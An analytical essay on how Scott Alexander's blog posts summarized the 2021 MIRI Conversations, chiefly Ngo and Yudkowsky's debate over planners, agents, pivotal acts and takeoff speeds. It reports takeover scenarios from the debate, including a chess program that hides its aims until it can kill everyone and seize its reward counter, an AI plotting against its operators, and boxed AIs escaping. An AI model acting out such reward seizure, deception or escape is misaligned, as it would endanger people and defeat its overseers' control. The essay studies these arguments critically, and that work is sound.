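# Scott Alexander's Summaries of the 2021 MIRI Conversations: What They Kept, Lost and Changed

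## The 2021 conversations and the two blog posts

The 2021 MIRI Conversations are chat logs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published the first, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), on 15 November 2021 and the last in March 2022. In nearly all of them, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues with researchers from other organizations about how hard it will be to align an AGI (get it to pursue the goals its builders intend) and how abruptly AI will change the world.

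The blogger Scott Alexander summarized two of these arguments in much shorter posts on Astral Codex Ten in January and April 2022. GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, lists the first log as a 99-minute read. The January post would take about 16 minutes at the same pace. Busy readers will probably learn about the debate from the post, so it matters whether Alexander's summary is accurate.

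### The people

Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had grown very pessimistic by the autumn of 2021. In an early September discussion that MIRI lists as background to the series, he called the situation "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research ideas of his own.

Richard Ngo worked on the Futures team at OpenAI and had written a report on AGI safety from first principles. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about the report and his talks with Yudkowsky. In the first talk, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he was uncertain how hard alignment would be, across a wide range of possible difficulties, and that the evidence of the previous decade had moved him towards the easier end. He did not come with a rival plan for alignment.

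*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Paul Christiano as a participant from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded that year. His debate with Yudkowsky started from his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argued that AI would transform the economy in visible stages. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated the talks with Ngo and also wrote a good deal in them. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind joined at various points.

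Alexander is a psychiatrist who has blogged about science, medicine and AI for years. In the April post he recalls that in 2008 he followed a debate on the same subject between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Long familiarity with a dispute helps a summarizer fill the gaps in a difficult transcript, but he may also fill them with things the speakers did not say.

### The logs

The participants talked on Discord, a chat platform, mostly in September 2021, with some exchanges running into late November. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series, which he collected as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. They edited the text lightly. According to the preface to the first log, the editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and moved some messages for flow, adding timestamps to show where. They withheld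 the names of people who preferred not to appear but cut nothing else of substance.

Besides the chat, the Ngo and Yudkowsky log includes running summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote in a shared Google Doc, other people's replies to those summaries, and remarks that Yudkowsky added in November, two months after the talk. On 12 September, for instance, Soares restated Yudkowsky's view of planning at length. Yudkowsky replied that evening and added another comment on 5 November. Anyone summarizing such a document has to choose between what a participant typed live, a colleague's more careful wording of it, and the participant's own later comments.

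When Yudkowsky reread the live part, he pointed out that he had come with hypotheses about what the real sticking point was and wanted to address those, while Ngo had come with questions. As a result, Yudkowsky often seems to dodge a question that he answers only later, or believes he does.

The log on *Takeoff Speeds* is structured differently. At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky read through Christiano's essay on 14 September and typed his reactions passage by passage. Yudkowsky and Christiano talked directly only afterwards, so for much of the log Christiano's side consists of quotations from an essay more than three years old, without his replies.

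Bensinger arranged the series in three parts. The first belongs mainly to Ngo and Yudkowsky:

- the log on alignment difficulty
- a second on AI capability gains
- the *Takeoff Speeds* log
- a conversation between Soares, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Yudkowsky on AGI cognition

Part two moves on to Christiano, starting with his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky about AI progress. Two essays follow, one by Yudkowsky criticizing attempts to forecast AGI from biology and a reply by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The part ends with three more conversation logs: one between Shulman and Yudkowsky, another with Christiano and Cotra, and a group discussion of technology forecasting.

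The third part opens with Ngo (2021), *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which MIRI published on 14 December. The last exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky came out on 21 February 2022, and the last between Christiano and Yudkowsky on 23 February. Both dates come from the notes to Barnett (2025), *2021 MIRI Conversations*, a podcast of the series with AI-generated voices. The final log, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, was posted to LessWrong on 28 February and to MIRI's site on 2 March. An open question session followed.

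Alexander wrote the January post before MIRI had published the final Ngo log, so he could not have used that log. By April he had access to the whole series.

| Text | Talks held | Published | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* | 5–12 September 2021 | 15 November 2021 | 30,000 |
| *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains* | 14 September 2021 | 18 November 2021 | 11,700 |
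| *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* | 14–15 September 2021 | 22 November 2021 | 18,000 |
| *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress* | 20–21 September 2021 | 25 November 2021 | 19,800 |
| Alexander's post on Ngo | – | January 2022 | 4,800 |
| Alexander's post on Christiano | – | April 2022 | 7,900 |

The figures for the first log and the two posts come from character counts. The figures for the other three logs come from GreaterWrong's reading times, multiplied by 300 words a minute, the rate that fits the first log. No figure includes readers' comments.

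### The two posts

Alexander titled the January post "Practically-A-Book Review: Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents". The first part is a joke with some basis, since 30,000 words would fill a short book. He told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he had been trudging through the dialogues and thought he might as well blog about the ones he had finished. He also thought they were worth the effort, because leading AI safety researchers seldom argue at this length in public.

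Alexander links to only one transcript, the first log, and warns that it is very long. That log is about six times as long as his January post. If the second Ngo log counts as part of the same debate, the two logs together are nearly nine times as long as the post.

Before covering Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano, Alexander wrote a post on biological anchors, Cotra's method of forecasting AGI from estimates of the computation that brains and evolution have used. He then published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in April. Its compression is harder to measure because, as Alexander explains, the real story is scattered over several posts and chat logs, and he tells it "as if it all happened at once". The two logs of late November are together just under five times as long as the post. The full ratio is higher, since Christiano and Yudkowsky carried on arguing in later logs.

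Both posts also reprint long passages from the debaters, so Alexander's own account is shorter than the totals suggest. In that space, he had to explain things that the debaters didn't need to explain to each other.

### The vocabulary of the debates

*Consequentialism* is the word most likely to mislead. Yudkowsky uses it for a kind of thinking, a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". In moral philosophy it names the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right, but that sense plays no part in either debate. In the comments under the first log, one reader traced Yudkowsky's usage to his 2007 essay, which describes an experiment with chimpanzees. An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key in a second transparent box, and so on back through five boxes. Another chain of five boxes leads to nothing. A chimpanzee then has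 to choose between two keys, one for each chain. To choose well it must work backwards from the food, and chimpanzees can learn to do this. An animal that only repeats whatever last got it a meal is not reasoning like this.

In the January post, Alexander distinguishes *tool AI* from *agent AI*. A tool AI does one kind of task very well and does no general planning. A self-driving program, for example, cannot decide to take up chess. An agent AI plans and acts to achieve goals, and may learn new skills or remove obstacles along the way. Alexander traces the case for building only tool AIs to the researcher Eric Drexler. The debaters mostly use other terms. Ngo describes systems as more or less "agentic", and Yudkowsky contrasts memorized shallow patterns with consequentialism.

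A *pivotal act* is an action, made possible by the first advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky thinks one is necessary because he expects that, once AGI can reach dangerous levels, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it and can choose to hold back. After that, too many people will have the code. His standard example is to build self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which modern AI runs. He doesn't propose doing this, but uses it to show how drastic the act would have to be. He says the one he has in mind would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable.

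The Christiano debate is about *takeoff*, the passage from AI as it was in 2021 to AI that transforms the world. Christiano defines a *slow takeoff* as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling 100%, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than anyone alive has seen. In a *fast takeoff*, AI transforms the world without this intermediate period of growth. Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021 that he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. MIRI's summaries call the two views soft and hard takeoff.

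*Recursive self-improvement* means AI that improves AI, so each gain helps produce the next. A system might write better training code, which its makers use to train a better system, which then writes even better code. Yudkowsky sketched a version of this in his comments on *Takeoff Speeds*: an AI helps with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind, the company has the next AI work on its own design, and a few rounds later the result is far beyond human control. He added that this was one possible course among many. Christiano accepts that self-improvement leads to runaway growth but denies that the growth has to begin with a jump. Ngo and Yudkowsky also debated the idea. Their second log began with Ngo's belief that Yudkowsky was wrong about recursive self-improvement and consequentialism for related reasons.

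### What a faithful summary has to get right

A summarizer must first attribute to each debater only claims he holds, which is harder than it sounds. After the first talk, Soares suggested that Ngo state explicitly that Yudkowsky does not think a safe AI is impossible to build. Yudkowsky thinks that the properties that would make an AI safe do not appear by default, and that people will probably not learn how to produce them in time. Soares granted that "you can't" is a reasonable shorthand for this, but he thought the difference was important because someone who believes the task is impossible has no reason to keep trying.

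Yudkowsky worried that a summary could report each of his claims correctly and still mislead readers about their weight. At the top of the first log, he asked people not to write that his "main idea" or "key point" was such-and-such, and to write that he "replied that" or "tried the counterargument that" instead. He explained that what he says in a conversation depends heavily on what the other person doubts. Soares gave the example of consequentialism, which Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed for hours. Yudkowsky considered it obvious background, and it took up so much of the conversation only because people in Ngo's circle disputed it. The amount of space a subject fills in a log is therefore a poor guide to its place in Yudkowsky's thinking. This makes the logs hard to summarize, because a summarizer has to leave out most of the text and must judge what matters to do so.

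Alexander also has to mark what he adds. A writer for a general audience needs examples and comparisons that the debaters never used, and he can supply them as long as the reader can tell whose they are. Yudkowsky's request applies here too, because "Eliezer replied that" reports what he wrote, while "Eliezer thinks the key point is" is a guess about what he thinks, and in Yudkowsky's experience such guesses are often wrong.

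Finally, the participants should be able to accept the summary. Their comments on the posts and a 2022 chat between Alexander and Yudkowsky provide direct evidence on this. The evidence needs some care, because a debater may let an error pass when it makes his side look better, or object to an accurate summary because he has since found a better way to make his case.

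## The Ngo debate retold: what the January post kept and what it added

Alexander quotes Ngo and Yudkowsky at length and almost word for word, but mainly from three passages. The first is Yudkowsky's account of pivotal acts, from the opening minutes of the first talk on 5 September 2021. The other two, part of a discussion about cats and nearly twenty minutes of argument about a planning machine, come from the next talk three days later. The rest of the post is Alexander's own explanation, so distortions are more likely there or at the points where he stopped quoting.

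### The hypothetical planner

The argument about the planning machine began before the passage that Alexander reprints. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. He said that if a superintelligence designs a strand of DNA, it isn't obviously safer for a person to retype the design into an email than for the machine to send it to a laboratory itself.

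Ngo then compared a planner to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. The visual cortex recognizes objects without pursuing goals, and Ngo asked why a planner couldn't produce plans the same way. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a route to an outcome. Anything that outputs working plans has therefore found routes to outcomes, even if it has no thoughts.

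Alexander's quotation starts with Ngo's next attempt, which imagines a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for reaching the goal from there. Its users give it a hypothetical situation that nobody is in. Ngo thought this planner differed from an agent trying to achieve goals in its actual situation. In a summary two days later, he said more clearly that the planner reasons about how to reach goals but doesn't choose its output in order to reach one.

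Yudkowsky granted that the planner could be coherently described and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans came to care about other things too. Similarly, a system trained on hypothetical problems may come to care about more than hypothetical problems. And a plan that would kill its readers in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one.

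He then set an exercise in which the safe-seeming planner, with nothing inside it changed, is given the actual world as its next hypothetical. This makes the planner dangerous, so the danger can't have come from some inner property of caring about reality. Yudkowsky located it in "the structure of planning".

Ngo felt they were getting closer. He suggested training the planner to give only the broad details of a plan, hoping this would shrink the adversarial component, which works against the people carrying out the plan, relative to the component that helps them. He accepted that the two components do not differ in kind and that nobody could separate them cleanly. Yudkowsky compared the idea to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep the good part.

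Soares then raised an objection he expected from readers, that the planner only describes plans that would work, whereas the frightening agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening thing. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system, for example to pass one program's output to another. Someone could add it without changing the planner.

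Alexander stops quoting there, but the exchange continues. Ngo told Soares that this was a nice way of phrasing one point he had been trying to make, and went on to argue for planners that output only a short description. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily build a safe one, a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He said that what matters is how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He also asked why, if people could follow a high-level plan for saving the world, they hadn't already thought of it.

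In his commentary, Alexander describes two safety features of the planner. The first is that it sits in a box and can only advise. He explains well that this helps little because people would have to build nanomachines from a schematic they can't check. He adds that Ngo "isn't banking on this first safety feature too hard". That is fair if it means that Ngo never claimed a box would hold a superintelligence. But a reader of the post wouldn't know that Ngo had just told Soares that the gap between describing a plan and executing it was one of his points.

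The other feature, in Alexander's words, is that the planner "doesn't realize the universe exists, or something to that effect". He imagines asking it how to defeat Voldemort and then how to end world hunger, and says that it would see little difference between the tasks. The example conveys Yudkowsky's point well, because the same machinery answers both questions. It is less fair to Ngo, who was talking about the purpose of the planner's answers. A planner could know about the real universe and still not choose its answers in order to change it. Alexander also says that Yudkowsky considered this feature "slightly better than nothing", which is weaker than Yudkowsky's own phrase, "noticeably less dangerous", which Alexander quotes just below.

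### GPT-∞

Alexander explains the shell-command remark with a thought experiment that he makes clear is his own. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues. GPT-∞ is an imagined version that does this infinitely well. Someone looking for an easy pivotal act could give it the opening of a paper that completely solves AI alignment and let it write the rest. Alexander imagines Ngo saying that a text predictor surely can't have a malevolent agent inside it. But someone could also ask GPT-∞ to describe what a malevolent superintelligent agent did in our present situation. Alexander reasons that if it gets every step right, it must contain a perfect model of such an agent, and would only have to connect that model to its output device to become one.

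GPT-∞ can model an agent without being one, just as a detective can work out a poisoner's next move without wanting anybody dead. Nothing drives it to act on the story it is writing, and Alexander admits that it isn't trying to add the missing line of code to itself. But the gap between modelling something and doing it is smaller for planning than for most things. Even a perfect simulation of a storm gets nobody wet, but to predict what a superintelligence would do, GPT-∞ has to find actions that would work, and anyone who reads them can carry them out. To that extent the thought experiment supports Yudkowsky, because the dangerous ability can exist before anyone gives the system a goal.

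Alexander is wrong about the malevolent character. In his telling, the request for an alignment paper looks innocent until the other request reveals that character. Yudkowsky thought the request for alignment research was dangerous from the start. In the first talk, he told Ngo that having an AI solve alignment would be even more dangerous than having it design nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

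In a parenthesis during the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky had addressed the proposal of a pivotal act "composed entirely of predicting text". He replied that anyone proposing this is trying to get fully general abilities by predicting text about deep reasoning, and that going through text doesn't help. Alexander doesn't quote this reply, which answers the same proposal without using a villain.

Alexander also moves the shell command inside the system. Yudkowsky called it an *outer* command that somebody adds around the planner. Ngo's summary of 10 September describes the single line of code slightly differently, as giving the planner our current situation as its input. Yudkowsky corrected several other phrases in that summary but not this one. In both descriptions, a person makes the change from outside. In Alexander's version, the missing connection is between the system's model of the agent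 and its output, and he worries that training could make that connection by accident.

While discussing AIs that do science, Yudkowsky raised the related worry that training might produce an active, experimenting scientist because that happened to be a simple solution. But Alexander's version assumes that a malevolent agent would earn more reward in training than a well-behaved tool. That is plausible when trainers reward a system for results, since it may find illicit ways to get them. The assumption fits GPT-∞ badly, because developers trained GPT-3 on existing text, and nothing the model wrote could change the text it had to predict. An infinitely good predictor would already have the best possible score, so an agent could not earn more reward.

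A language model was an odd choice for explaining Yudkowsky in any case, because he suspected that adding layers to GPT-3 would not be enough to produce a true AGI. GPT-3 also lacked something he expected the lethal system to have, a dial that makes it more dangerous, much as operators can make DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero search further ahead.

AI companies now train language models to use tools and carry out long tasks, and run them as agents. So people do make the connection that Yudkowsky described, deliberately, because it is useful. But this doesn't test his exercise, because the companies retrain the models for the work, while in his exercise nothing inside the planner changes. It also doesn't settle whether training a model only to predict text could turn it into an agent by accident.

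### "Consequentialist" as "agent-like"

Below Ngo's description of the planner, Alexander adds a note that both sides use "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". The note is useful because it keeps readers from thinking of moral philosophy. The debaters also made rough translations of this kind. When Ngo called GPT-3 "not agentic", Yudkowsky put this in his own terms, saying that its training hadn't run across deep enough problem-solving patterns.

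But Alexander's translation doesn't work in the passage it accompanies. Ngo distinguishes a system that makes consequentialist plans from one that is a consequentialist. With Alexander's substitution, the first becomes a system that makes "agent-like plans", a phrase that means very little.

It suits Yudkowsky even less. A few minutes earlier, he had told Ngo that the work is the consequentialist thing, not the system that does it. Soares restated this in his notes of 12 September, writing that "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He asked Ngo to imagine a plan for founding and running a start-up that succeeds virtually every time someone follows it. Such a plan has to include ways of spotting competitors, finding their weak points and responding to them. A plan that works whatever obstacles arise must contain instructions for getting back on course, which makes it powerful,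 and frightening if it is aimed at the wrong target. Soares pointed out that someone can find the plan frightening without believing that an "agent-like" system wrote it. He was explicitly setting aside Alexander's meaning of "agent".

The hypothetical planner that the argument is about also fits neither of Alexander's two categories. It can plan for any situation, so it isn't a tool, and it isn't trying to achieve anything, so it isn't an agent. Alexander seems to notice the problem, since he ends up describing it as "good at thinking like agents, or about agents, or whatever".

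Later Alexander equates "tool AI" with the "epistemic" systems the debaters discuss, which model the world without acting on it. Ngo did use the word this way when he asked about an "epistemic subsystem" that could make better plans than any human. But Yudkowsky objected to the classification that Alexander adopts. He said the idea confused him and asked what makes a system epistemic if it searches through possible futures and outputs the high-scoring ones.

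In the passage that Alexander reprints, Yudkowsky worries that people will imagine a "bone-deep difference of agentiness", with goals and drives present in one system and absent in the other. The split between tools and agents brings that picture back. Before this warning, Alexander says that an agent's real goal may be to turn the world into paperclips, and he presents Drexler and Ngo as asking why anyone would want a "creepy ghost in the shell". Near the end he writes that he is convinced "oracle AIs can accidentally become agent AIs", where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, whereas in Yudkowsky's exercise the planner stays the same and gets a different input.

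Alexander does the same when he explains human intelligence. He says that people can prove theorems because they have "a consequentialist drive to seek coherence and useful patterns in data". Yudkowsky claimed that people prove theorems by reusing ways of reasoning that their ancestors applied to handaxes and to one another, and he mentioned no drive. Alexander also applies the phrase "memorized shallow patterns" to modern tool AIs in general, while Yudkowsky used it to describe GPT-3.

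The two categories make it clear to a newcomer why someone might fear a machine that makes plans but not a chess engine. They are least helpful for understanding Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo, because Yudkowsky denied that the danger starts at the line between the categories.

### Ngo's case and Drexler's

Alexander says that Ngo's side of the argument is "in some ways a recapitulation" of Drexler's case for tool AI. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky mentions Drexler in the log. Alexander knew the argument from reviewing Drexler's report in *Book Review*, a 2019 post on his earlier blog. He is partly using the debate to settle a question of his own, since he tells readers of the January post that the argument convinced him at first and that Yudkowsky's reply has now changed his mind.

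In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that researchers usually picture a superintelligent system as the mind of a rational agent maximizing some measure of value. He argues that they borrowed this picture from an idealized model of human decision-makers. He proposes looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what services the systems provide. An economy could have superhuman services for every task without any one system that has goals of its own. Drexler still allows that agents may appear, and he expects that people could build dangerous ones fairly easily.

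The distinction between tools and agents is older than his report. Holden Karnofsky raised it with Yudkowsky in 2012, citing Google Maps as a tool that shows a route and leaves the driver to decide. Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but a programmer has to specify how the system picks its suggestions and can get this wrong. If the system is designed to favor plans that people will understand and predictions that come true, it might tell a patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair could make the prediction come true. By 2021 Yudkowsky had been answering versions of this proposal for nine years, which may help explain his impatience with Ngo's variations.

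The comparison with Drexler is partly fair. Ngo talked about a system that might understand only mathematics, or mathematics and a few sciences, better than people do, and his write-up of 25 September starts from the "grand challenges" in AI that fairly narrow systems have already met. But his main claim in the log is that people could build AIs that understand the world significantly better than humans do while being significantly less agentic. Such an AI might know a great deal about everything, whereas Alexander's examples of a self-driving program and a chess engine suggest something much narrower.

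Alexander also gets the timing wrong. He writes that the debate is about whether the tools' "winning streak" can "continue forever", and that Ngo is hopeful it might. Ngo didn't predict that. He was willing to suppose that, past some level of intelligence, AIs would need the deep problem-solving patterns that lead them to pursue goals in the world. But he thought there might be a lot of room between human intelligence and that level, enough for AIs to help solve alignment before anyone built the dangerous kind. A window of a few years would be enough for him, so Alexander's version of his view is much easier to argue against.

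Near the end of the post, Alexander wonders whether a boxed AI could be smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to escape. He presents this as a doubt the debate left him with, but Ngo had raised nearly the same question in the first talk. Ngo asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand things could get before it decided to take over the world. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that an AGI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but that he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

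Alexander took his doubt to Yudkowsky because the whole discussion had struck him as conceptual, with few probabilities. Yudkowsky replied that even when a great pessimist gives a plan a 99% chance of working, its real chance is perhaps 50%, and that when a "loony optimist" says 60%, the real chance is below 1%. The exchange is useful new material because it shows how heavily Yudkowsky discounts everyone's plans, but it doesn't show how wide the useful range is.

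### The chess program that seizes its reward

Before describing the debate, Alexander lists assumptions that both men seem to accept, "if only for the sake of argument". One is that an AI will probably malfunction catastrophically unless its makers specifically prevent it. He thinks this assumption comes from a deep suspicion of reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward a system for success and so strengthen whatever it did to succeed.

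His illustration is a chess program. Its makers tell it to push a number in its memory as high as possible, and they raise the number whenever it wins. This works until changing the number directly becomes easier than winning. People might stop the program from doing that, and it could turn their atoms into chips to hold more digits, so once it is strong enough, it does better to kill everyone and then set the number itself. Until then, its best strategy is to play good chess, and from the outside it would look like a program that enjoys chess.

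Alexander added the story of the reward counter, which is not in the log. He says that, as far as he knows, neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo is committed to it, and then offers a version closer to what they said. In that version, evolution taught people to have children, but they learned to want sex, and birth control separated the two. Yudkowsky made a similar point about genetic fitness in the first talk. He said that when you optimize hard for something, you get things that went along with it in training rather than the thing itself. Ngo replied with the example he had seen discussed most, an AI that does whatever gets a high rating from people instead of what they want. That is close to reward-seeking, but neither of them described a machine rewriting its own score.

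The two versions don't fit together very well. If the trainers have no idea what the program is learning, as Alexander says, they can't assume that it learns to care about the counter. The suspicion of reinforcement learning is also closer to Ngo's view than to Yudkowsky's. Ngo said he would be much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason. Yudkowsky worries about any powerful method of optimization.

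A bigger problem with offering the story as common ground is that its chess program, which secretly plans to kill everyone, is the kind of system Ngo doubted would appear by default. He agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult, but he wasn't convinced that people would have to face that version of the problem. He thought training could produce a theorem-prover far beyond human ability with no goals about the outside world. Readers who accept the story as background have already given up much of Ngo's case. The story also conflicts with Alexander's own explanation a few paragraphs later, which relies on chess programs being harmless and says that even an infinitely good chess engine might have no idea how to drive a car.

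### Did Ngo accept the pivotal act?

Alexander writes that Yudkowsky set out the need for a pivotal act "without much pushback from Richard". This accurately describes the first few minutes. Ngo responded by proposing his own pivotal act, which was to make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

Ngo was more reluctant towards the end of the first talk, when he said his ideas about pivotal acts weren't very specific. He was unsure how the geopolitics would work, or how long the world would have between roughly human-level AGI and the kind that threatens everyone. Yudkowsky suggested that optimists should say what they know that makes alignment look feasible, not only what they can't rule out. Ngo thought this was fair, but said the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky offered to discuss that objection, but Ngo chose to keep to one subject and work within the framing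 for the time being.

He returned to it briefly in the second talk, mentioning two possible acts from an earlier document. AI could help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race. Or it could help produce arguments and demonstrations that frighten world leaders into slowing progress. Yudkowsky rejected both. He thought governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that sufficiently persuasive arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, about the worst domain for trying to align an AI. Ngo didn't pursue it, saying he could contribute more on how minds work and that geopolitics was more sensitive to discuss in public.

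Ngo pushed back only briefly, but what he said shows that he had set the disagreement aside. Alexander's phrase about accepting things for the sake of argument covers this, if readers still remember it when they reach the discussion of the pivotal act.

Alexander's account of Yudkowsky's side is better. He explains that it might be easier to align an AI that thinks only about specific domains. He quotes nothing to support this, but Yudkowsky did say something similar. Yudkowsky expected any alignment method that works in practice to be 98% a matter of stopping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need. However, Alexander cuts Yudkowsky's assurance that he doesn't plan to melt any GPUs, but keeps melted GPUs as his running example.

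### The cat, the mouse and willpower

The cat came up in the second talk because Ngo wanted to know where consequentialism is in an animal. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that the visual cortex mostly recognizes patterns, and Yudkowsky observed that no animal is just a visual cortex. Ngo suggested that most of a cat's consequentialism lies between the visual cortex and the motor cortex, which controls movement. Yudkowsky disagreed but said his neuroanatomy was rusty, and Ngo didn't know enough to pursue the point.

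Yudkowsky then gave a different kind of answer, calling a cat a "baby consequentialist". When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts small parts of its brain. The cat later uses those parts without searching for anything, and they all push it towards catching mice because of how they were adjusted. Someone looking through the brain for the part that plans might never find it, even though the cat as a whole reliably catches mice.

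Alexander says the exchange about the cat interested him for reasons "totally unrelated to AI". He guesses that Yudkowsky, like him, found the neuroscience dull, although judging from the log, the two men seem to have run out of knowledge. The cat matters a good deal to the debate. Less than an hour later, Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be non-consequentialist in the way that the visual cortex is, and that question led to the hypothetical planner. And if a cat can pursue mice without any part that looks like a planner, inspecting an AI's parts for something agent-like may not reveal what the whole system will do. Alexander treats the passage as a digression and so misses a good argument against his own two categories.

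The end of the discussion excited Alexander. Ngo proposed that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky preferred to say that evolution had produced various local rules, such as learning from success or failure and searching through imagined plans, and he didn't think of them as levels.

Alexander draws a theory of willpower from this. In his example, a heroin addict has one dollar left and can spend it on heroin or on food for his child. Conditioning pulls him towards the drug, while his considered values favour the child. Alexander had long wondered how the brain decides between them. He finds an answer in Yudkowsky's view that both are simply plans, and the brain strengthens whichever kind has produced more reward in the past, as it would when choosing between McDonald's and Pizza Hut.

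He calls this Yudkowsky's "(implied)" answer, but the theory is Alexander's own. Yudkowsky said that evolution produced both rules, but not that the brain compares their results on a single scale or that reward decides the winner. Two rules on the same footing could compete in many other ways. The theory also doesn't explain how people choose plans they have imagined but never tried, since those plans have no record of past reward. Alexander's last sentence on the subject switches to *expected* reward, which would let a new plan compete, but then some part of the brain has to estimate what the plan is worth. He may still be right about addiction.

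## What the January post left out

Alexander had to drop most of the first log. The omissions that matter are arguments that readers need to judge who had the better case, and that Alexander could have known about when he wrote.

### What Alexander could have read

The January post, *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022), came out on 18 January 2022. MIRI had published the first log nine weeks earlier and the second three days after that, and Ngo's written statement of his case had been public for five weeks. By 25 November, Bensinger was sharing extracts from the public discussion of the second log, in a message that the Shah log later reproduced.

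| Missing from the post | Where it appears | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's claim about which abilities come first | First log | 15 November 2021 |
| Whether training can keep an AI's mind on its task | First log | 15 November 2021 |
| Soares's laser analogy | First log | 15 November 2021 |
| Ngo's doubts about consequentialism as a concept | First log, then at length in the second | 15 and 18 November 2021 |
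| How governments will react to AI | Second log and Ngo's document | 18 November and 14 December 2021 |
| Ngo's written case | Ngo's document | 14 December 2021 |
| The last talk between Ngo and Yudkowsky | Log of 4 October | 21 February 2022 |
| Comments on the debate by Shah and others | Shah log | 28 February 2022 |

The October talk was published after the post. According to MIRI's index, the talk covered "shallow cognition" versus "deep generality" and how much thinking a pivotal act requires. The log by Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky, which opens with summaries of the Ngo debate, also came out after the post, as did Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), whose audio edition dates from 23 January.

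Alexander linked only to the first log, so he may not have read the second log or Ngo's document by then. That wouldn't explain why he left out the ordering claim and the laser analogy, since both are in the first log.

### Ngo's ordering claim

On 8 September, Ngo summarized the first talk in a shared document. In describing his own position, he used a breakthrough in alignment research as the pivotal act. He thought AGIs would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He argued that research requires less agency, roughly meaning large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

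This order would give people the window that Ngo hoped to use for solving alignment. He expected it mainly because he thought humans were a misleading guide to AI. Evolution shaped people to survive in a harsh environment and to compete in societies that rewarded power, and it barely selected for scientific ability. Parents also can't pass on what they know through their genes, so every child has to learn it again. Ngo called this the genetic bottleneck and thought it had made humans more agentic. A neural network trained on mathematics or science is under much less pressure of this kind. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might interpret the data brilliantly but forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

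Yudkowsky accepted more of this than a reader of the post would guess. He agreed about the bottleneck, and he thought an AI trained to prove theorems might be relatively slow to generalize to taking over the world. But he didn't think alignment research was much like proving theorems. Computers can check proofs, but people have to judge scientific results, and scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments. He compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, when the two skills have so much in common that training for one produces the other.

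He also doubted that an AI would stay within limits set by its training. As he recalled, the language model TransformerXL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. He expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world. Ngo's argument could still hold, since a few years might be enough. The two disagree about what an AI could safely do in that time.

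Ngo made the question more precise shortly after Alexander's quotation ends. He asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share has to be so small that the AI never completes the thought.

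This is a good answer to the figure of 1%, but it leaves open whether training could push the share low enough. When Ngo summarized the argument as a claim that no training regime could do this, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he meant only the methods people would come up with first, in the few months or years available.

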